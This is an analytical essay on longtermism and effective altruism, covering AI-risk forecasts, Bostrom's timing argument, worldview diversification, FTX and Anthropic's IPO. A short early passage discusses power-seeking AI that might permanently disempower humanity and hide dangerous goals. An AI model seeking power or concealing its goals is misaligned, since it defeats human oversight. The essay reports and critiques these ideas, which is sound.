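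By late 2026, many people who work on AI expected powerful AI well before 2040. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026 and perhaps a few years later, according to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) were unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. People who build AI or campaign against it are not a neutral sample, but on any of these dates most people now alive would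 be among those at risk.

Even if AGI arrives early, that doesn't show it is dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the best-known argument that AGI is dangerous: power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI would try to get it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity, and he finds no good proof that they would.

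Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That is little evidence of how a far more capable system would act on its own, and Thorstad grants that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. But if he is right and the risk is tiny, near-termists lose their reason to work on AI first. Strong longtermists could still prioritise AI at much lower probabilities, though they would then have to defend fanaticism.

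### The gamble on utopia

Samuel's "galaxy-brain" longtermist takes big risks for the sake of utopia. MacAskill described to Samuel a "tech bro" who sees a 5% chance of dying in an AGI catastrophe and a 10% chance of a blissful utopia, and rushes ahead. If an ordinary life counts as 1, death counts as 0, and life goes on as before in the other 85% of cases, the gamble is worth 0.85 + 0.10U, where U is the value of life in utopia. This is better than leaving things alone if U is more than 1.5, and life in a real utopia would probably be worth more than that.

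MacAskill said this is "not the sort of person I want building AGI", and that he would accept a delay even if AGI then came after his death. He thinks you can care a great deal about reaching a good future without letting that goal override every other moral constraint. Samuel asked whether excitable technologists would grasp the distinction, or whether it was "too subtle by half". He answered, "Maybe that's accurate."

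The gambler's sum leaves out the option of waiting. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that slow progress wastes an astronomical number of potential lives, because it delays the settlement of space. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth millions of years of delay. If 20 years of safety research would cut the extinction risk from launching AGI from 5% to 4%, a strong longtermist should wait.

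Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a very different answer by counting only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now, with a risk x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

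(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

On these assumptions, waiting 20 years is much worse than launching now. Launching now at a 5% risk gives each person 1,330 expected years of life. If they wait, about 39% of them die before the launch, and the average falls to about 830 years, even with the lower risk. When Bostrom adds safety progress to his model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

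This complicates Samuel's image of a railway line. A reader who rejects the total view, as Samuel does, and believes AI could extend life this much has a stronger reason to hurry than a strong longtermist does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

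Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You would refuse, and the driver would have no right to jump without asking. Häggström doesn't require everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority to consent. His objection is good because Bostrom's averages combine people with very different interests. An 85-year-old may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child would have time to wait.

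In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries about utilitarians inside AI companies. The longtermist argument for delay assumes that human extinction would leave nothing valuable behind. But if AI systems can have good lives, a utilitarian might think that a universe full of happy AIs is worth the risk of losing humanity. Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep AI under human control, and that utilitarian employees who see this as a disastrous lock-in release their systems anyway. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive.

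Hendrycks's evidence doesn't show that such people are about to act. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimate. Hendrycks also lists personal ties between Anthropic staff and EA, including two marriages and a shared house, but we can't infer anyone's beliefs from these ties. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. A utilitarian has good reason to fear an AI with arbitrary goals, because it might fill the universe with things of no value.

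Hendrycks is right, though, that longtermism favours caution much less clearly if AIs could be worthy successors. Samuel comes close to this point when she describes Bostrom's idea of running huge numbers of happy digital people, but she doesn't ask what would then be lost if biological humans died out. Hendrycks proposes that the US government block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI can do more of the research itself. Officials would then decide which moral theories AI developers may act on.

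### Splitting the budget

Samuel prefers worldview diversification, which Cotra worked on at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with hundreds of millions of dollars to give away. Each moral outlook gets its own pot of money, which the funder fills in three steps.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and gives 60% credence to near-termism and 40% to longtermism. Within near-termism, it gives two-thirds to the view that we should care mainly about humans and one-third to the view that animals matter as well. It then finds an unusually good chance to end the caging of hens in a large country, and moves $5 million from each of the other two views' budgets to pay for it. Finally, it gives longtermism an extra $10 million, taken equally from the other two, because, on that view, far more is at stake.

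| Step | Near-term, humans | Near-term, with animals | Long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by credence | $40m | $20m | $40m |
| Adjust for opportunities | $35m | $30m | $35m |
| Add a bonus for high stakes | $30m | $25m | $45m |

A foundation that simply maximised expected value would probably give the whole $100 million to longtermism, since future people outnumber everyone else. The bonus makes the difference, but the method has no rule for how big it should be. If it grew in proportion to the number of people a view's supporters claim to help, longtermism would again get everything, so somebody has to limit the bonus by judgement.

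Samuel presents worldview diversification as the result of Cotra's assignment, but the idea is a little older. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, published an essay under that name in December 2016. He argued that a funder should put substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, partly because extra money does less and less good within any one of them.

Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) describes how it still supports very different causes, including campaigns for more housing, the removal of lead from paint, and AI safety. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Coefficient Giving has provided $336 million for AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals we intend. This spread of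 causes fits worldview diversification, but we can't tell from a list of grants what credences, if any, lie behind it.

### Who gets a say?

Samuel then asks who gets to set those credences. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk relies on a belief system that few people share, which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and great hopes for technology. They call it "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous" to tie a question about everyone's survival to the beliefs of a powerful minority. Cremer wants people lower down to have some control over funding, and wants funders to pay for critical work, because researchers who depend on a few donors may keep their doubts to themselves. She also suggests citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people hear the evidence, debate it and decide. Countries have already used them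 for climate and abortion policy.

Longtermists can reply that an assembly leaves out the people with the most at stake, those not yet born, and that living people neglect them. But the same objection applies to philosophers and billionaires, and a random sample at least doesn't favour the rich.

They can also say that private donors should be free to back unpopular causes. Nobody expects a malaria charity to put its budget to a public vote, and Olvera recalls that giving cash to poor people once seemed far-fetched. This is a good defence of a donor who pays for pandemic research, but not of a company that builds AGI while believing that it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, because the company is risking other people's lives. An assembly could decide how much of that risk a government should allow, even though it couldn't work out how likely the catastrophe is.

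The article also describes how concentrated the money was. Samuel reported that EA had roughly $26.6 billion behind it, enough for both near-termist and longtermist projects. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was giving out millions, and MacAskill helped decide where they went. To spread the decisions, the fund had started a regranting programme, which gave selected people budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to pass on. Samuel writes that this programme had already given out more than $130 million, but the whole fund reported a total close to that in the same summer, so the regranters' share was probably much smaller. The fund chose the regranters, so the programme gave outsiders no power over the fund.

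On 11 November 2022, two months after the article came out, Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence. Much of the wealth people had counted as EA's was his. That November, Vox told readers it had paused the 2023 reporting project for which his foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had given Future Perfect a grant. There is no sign that the grant softened the article, which uses Bankman-Fried as an example of a donor with too much influence over longtermism.

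In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) blames EA's ideas for the affair. MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012 to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Torres thinks earning to give teaches people to put consequences before integrity. But the fraud violated the side-constraints that MacAskill's book defends. Cremer's complaint about structure doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A movement that relies so heavily on one donor needs to judge his character correctly, and EA's leaders misjudged Bankman-Fried's.

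### Anthropic's money

The same argument now concerns Anthropic, an AI company that went public on 19 November 2026 and whose founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the IPO has created millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or at least "EA-curious". Torres expects the IPO to bring the movement billions of dollars. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days, though he now denies any link.

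The conflict of interest doesn't require bad faith. If a charity's donors hold Anthropic shares, the charity could lose income by campaigning to halt AI development.

Alexander defends the people who warn about AI. The leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and academics with no ties to industry are just as concerned. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are a marketing trick, but sincere people can still be influenced by who pays them.

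Olvera defends EA, arguing that critics judge it by a loud minority. The movement has saved about 340,000 lives, according to figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its members' work has nothing to do with predictions of doom. Olvera also says that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with recruits who never cared about EA. This matters more now that the Trump administration has attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

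Some insiders are less comfortable with the separation. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, and warns that the movement is going too far in this direction. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that EA should help make the transition to a society with AGI go well, rather than fade away or retreat to global health and animal welfare. This would include work on neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. If Anthropic's new shareholders fund that work, some of it will have to examine their own power.

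## How was the article received, and did it change public understanding?

Samuel wanted many more people to help decide what longtermism becomes, which requires knowing what it is. There is little evidence that the article improved public understanding. It led to a podcast, several Wikipedia footnotes cite it, and a few writers refer to it, but other events have mostly shaped the public argument about effective altruism.

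The first response came from Vox itself. On 13 September 2022, a week after the article, Samuel and the journalist Bryan Walsh interviewed MacAskill for about an hour in Vox's *Who decides how we'll save the future?* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Weeds. According to its description, the episode is about how to make life better for future generations and who gets to make those decisions, which is also the question Samuel ends her article on. The show notes list the article next to another Vox piece, "Effective altruism's longtermist goals for the future don't hurt people in the present", whose title contradicts Samuel's third objection. MacAskill was willing to discuss the criticism with its author, but the notes don't include his answers or indicate whether the discussion changed his mind.

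Direct replies from effective altruists or their critics are hard to find, which is a little surprising because effective altruists often answer criticism at length. A year earlier, *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* had rejected both Torres's attacks and the strong longtermism it attributed to Ord and MacAskill. Ord and MacAskill both objected in the comments, and Manheim added a note conceding that the post had picked an easy target. People in the movement had already argued over the difference between weak and strong longtermism, so they may have seen little in Samuel's version to rebut. Timing may also have mattered, because FTX collapsed nine weeks after the article came out and became a more urgent subject of debate.

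### Three critics in one autumn

Samuel's article appeared during a burst of publicity. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), published in Salon four days later, lists articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and TIME.

Both critics noticed that MacAskill promotes a mild longtermism in public while thinking that the strong version is probably right. Samuel wants readers to keep the two views apart, while Torres thinks they are the same view, presented in a more appealing way. Torres quotes a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill preferred the milder definition, partly because it would appeal to policymakers and business leaders. Torres adds that MacAskill barely mentions digital people in his book, although they account for the largest numbers in his paper with Greaves. MacAskill told a Reddit user who asked about this that he had run out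 of space, but Torres guesses that he was afraid of sounding bizarre.

The forum post does show MacAskill choosing a definition with an audience in mind, but not hiding his beliefs, since he stated them in the same public post and repeated them to Samuel. Torres's theory also doesn't explain why Ord disowned the strong view in a discussion among fellow effective altruists, where he had little reason to soften it. The point about digital people is better, because someone who read only the book would miss an important part of the argument.

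Torres is least convincing about Ord's estimate that humanity faces a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. Torres suggests that Ord chose the odds of Russian roulette because they are memorable, and frightening enough to attract money without making people give up. But Ord also estimated each risk separately, and his figures for AI and engineered pandemics alone add up to about 1 in 7.5. These figures are guesses too, but once he had made them, he couldn't choose the total freely.

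In October, MIT Technology Review focused instead on the movement's funding and demographics. It reported that a political action committee set up by Bankman-Fried had spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, that Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI, and that a 2020 survey found the EA community to be 71% male and 76% white. It also interviewed critics from outside the movement, including Farhad Ebrahimi, who runs a foundation that funds communities hit hard by climate change. He said that EA's way of choosing causes for other people sounded like a "benevolent dictator".

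This reporting describes who holds power in EA better than Samuel's article does, but it describes the ideas more crudely. The magazine defines longtermism only as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems, and notes that climate change is not a core longtermist cause. Samuel had told readers who care about climate change that they were probably longtermists already, so people who read both articles could reasonably have been confused about what longtermism is.

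MIT Technology Review may have used Samuel's reporting. It wrote that MacAskill had recently worried about people confusing his philosophy with Elon Musk's "worldview", which is almost exactly what he told Samuel a month earlier. If her interview was the source, the magazine quoted him without the distinction the quotation was meant to support. The magazine's article argues in response that a movement seeking a wide audience can't expect everyone to follow its founders' exact beliefs.

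All three critics relied on Cremer and Kemp's paper *Democratising Risk*. Samuel interviewed Cremer, the magazine interviewed Kemp, and Torres called the paper "excellent". The complaint that a few funders shape the whole field reached the public by at least three routes within about six weeks, so its spread can't be attributed to any one of them.

### What Wikipedia and scholars took from it

The clearest sign of the piece's lasting use is on Wikipedia, whose longtermism article cited it eight times in early December 2026, more often than most of its other sources. People who look up the term may therefore read sentences based partly on Samuel's work, though some of those sentences match what she wrote more closely than others.

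Wikipedia's editors cite Samuel's article, together with MacAskill's 2019 post, for his definition of strong longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future is "the key moral priority of our time". Samuel also distinguishes "a" priority from "the" priority, but her article doesn't contain that definition, so it supports the idea while the wording depends on MacAskill's post.

The sentence on lock-in fits Samuel's article less well. It gives human extinction as an example of a "value lock in" event, but that example is Greaves and MacAskill's. Samuel writes about locking in benefits through norms and regulations. Extinction is also an odd example because value lock-in normally means one set of values becoming permanent, and extinction leaves nobody to hold any values.

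In a third sentence, Wikipedia's editors report critics' worry that the most radical forms of strong longtermism could justify atrocities for "astronomical" future value. Samuel says that such high stakes could justify almost anything, and quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin on Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, who thought any sacrifice was justified to create a perfect society. But she says this about her third station, galaxy-brain longtermism, and she never uses the word "astronomical". Wikipedia's editors have merged her second and third stations, and they use neither "weak longtermism" nor "galaxy-brain longtermism". The encyclopedia has therefore spread her account of the objections without the distinctions she draws between the views.

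Academics have made less use of the article. In *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, Gorichanaz (2024) cites Samuel and Torres as critics of longtermism in "the public sphere". Gorichanaz considers whether designers should try to serve all of humanity over the long term instead of a product's users. He argues that it is easy to arrive at MacAskill's practical advice without longtermism, such as considering vegetarianism, taking a meaningful job and becoming an activist.

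This resembles Samuel's claim that longtermism with sensible limits is just "intergenerational justice" with more mathematics. But one citation in a list of further reading isn't enough evidence that Gorichanaz got the idea from her. He also leaves out the book's main practical concerns, such as engineered pandemics and AI, where longtermism makes more difference to what people should do. Greaves and Tarsney later divided longtermism into different versions too, but they used different labels from Samuel's.

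### Samuel after FTX

The reception of Samuel's next article on the movement is easier to trace. On 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Vox published "Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning". Two days later, Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quoted it to explain the link between the fraud and moral philosophy. The passage describes the lunch at which MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to pursue earning to give instead of a career in animal welfare.

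Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, then asked why the crudest kind of utilitarianism is the one that spreads outside universities, when philosophers have developed versions that respect rights. In September, Samuel had similarly asked MacAskill whether excitable technologists would grasp his distinctions. One answer in the post is that every moral theory gets cruder as it spreads, and that nobody expects believers to give up God because some people thought he had sent them on a crusade. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also gives people who popularise the theory a reason to plan for misreadings.

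A comment below the post contains a better example of galaxy-brain thinking than any in Samuel's article. Avram Hiller quoted a March 2022 interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with a small caveat. When Cowen asked about playing repeatedly, Bankman-Fried replied that this might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

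Each round raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22%, but the chance that anyone is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Samuel's only example of someone who might reason like this about AI was a "tech bro" MacAskill imagined, but one of longtermism's biggest donors had reasoned this way about the whole world six months before she wrote the article.

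It is less clear whether Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere. Soon after FTX's collapse, he told the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. Daily Nous first took this as an admission about his altruism. The commenter Eden Lin replied that he was disowning only his earlier claim that people shouldn't do wrong for the greater good. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried could have been a sincere utilitarian who thought ordinary rules didn't apply to him. Other commenters disagreed, and a few text messages aren't enough to establish what he believed or why he committed fraud.

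Samuel later guest-hosted the Vox podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, in which she and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy discussed EA's links to utilitarianism and how the movement might reform. The episode notes list nine references, including Samuel's November article, a set of reform proposals by Cremer, and Karnofsky's essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". The September article isn't listed. Samuel was still interested in who controls the movement, but she did not return to the three stations. Her part in the debates of 2025 and 2026 is hard to trace.

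### Do people now tell the versions apart?

Four years after the article, longtermism was still new to some people who follow politics for a living. The political journalist who wrote Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* in September 2026 had been only loosely aware of EA and of rationalism, an overlapping movement devoted to clearer reasoning. The journalist began reading about them after a Twitter thread by the AI researcher Jacob Coxon set off public alarm about AI.

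The essay merges effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism into "ERL" and calls the popular versions a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", but it also describes EA's simplest form as good advice that is "almost impossible to disagree with". The writer, a newcomer, had worked out for himself that a sensible idea and a strange one share a name, which is much of what Samuel wanted readers to see. He also refused to conclude that AI must be safe because some people who fear it have odd beliefs, which is a common mistake.

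American officials were less careful that month. Forlini reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration wanted to avoid regulating AI because it feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market, and Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to legislation.

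The movement is an easy target for this kind of campaign. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, almost the same as in the 2020 survey. But the slogan applies to everyone in EA, including people who only buy malaria nets and have no view on AI.

Critics on the left also tend to treat EA as a single bloc, and their arguments about money and power don't require them to separate weak longtermism from strong. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It also reports an uproar over the hiring of Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Bankman-Fried's business who was convicted of fraud, by Manifund, an EA fundraising body. Torres examined longtermism's definitions line by line in 2022, but by September 2026 was calling the whole movement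 "a dangerous cult".

The administration's campaign doesn't seem to have calmed people. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that feeling against AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. One poll can't show growth, and any increase would have more obvious causes than Samuel's 2022 article. Coxon's thread had just alarmed people, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also issued loud warnings.

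The 63% also doesn't measure support for longtermism, since people can fear AI because of what it might do to them. To find out whether the public draws Samuel's distinctions, a pollster would have to ask people whether the far future is one priority among several or outweighs all the others, and how much they would give up for it today.
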